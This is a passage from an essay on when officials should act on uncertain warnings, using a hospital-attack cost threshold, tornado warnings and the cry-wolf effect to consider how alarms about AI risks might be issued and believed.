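If D is $30 million in the hospital example, the threshold rises from 2% to 4.9%. The government should still act on the unreliable source's 5.6%, but one more doubt about the source would change the decision. Quiet preparations avoid most of the $30 million cost, because a ministry can install backup systems without announcing an emergency, and nobody will feel deceived if the attack never comes.

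It is unclear how far the tornado results apply to AI. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year and has minutes to decide whether to go to the cellar. Warnings about AI are rarer, and governments and companies would mostly have to respond with expensive measures that take months or years. An official who spends $100 million on a threat that never appears may find it much harder to get money for the next one. Unlike the family, though, she has time to examine the evidence.

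How people issue a warning can also affect whether others believe the next one. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* quotes Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the cry-wolf effect, on research suggesting that too many false alarms make people more reluctant to respond. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) adds that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open about their warnings. For AI, that would mean publishing the probability along with the alarm. If an official says that the chance of an attack is one in seven and explains why protection is justified at those odds, the public will know to expect about six in seven such warnings to be false.
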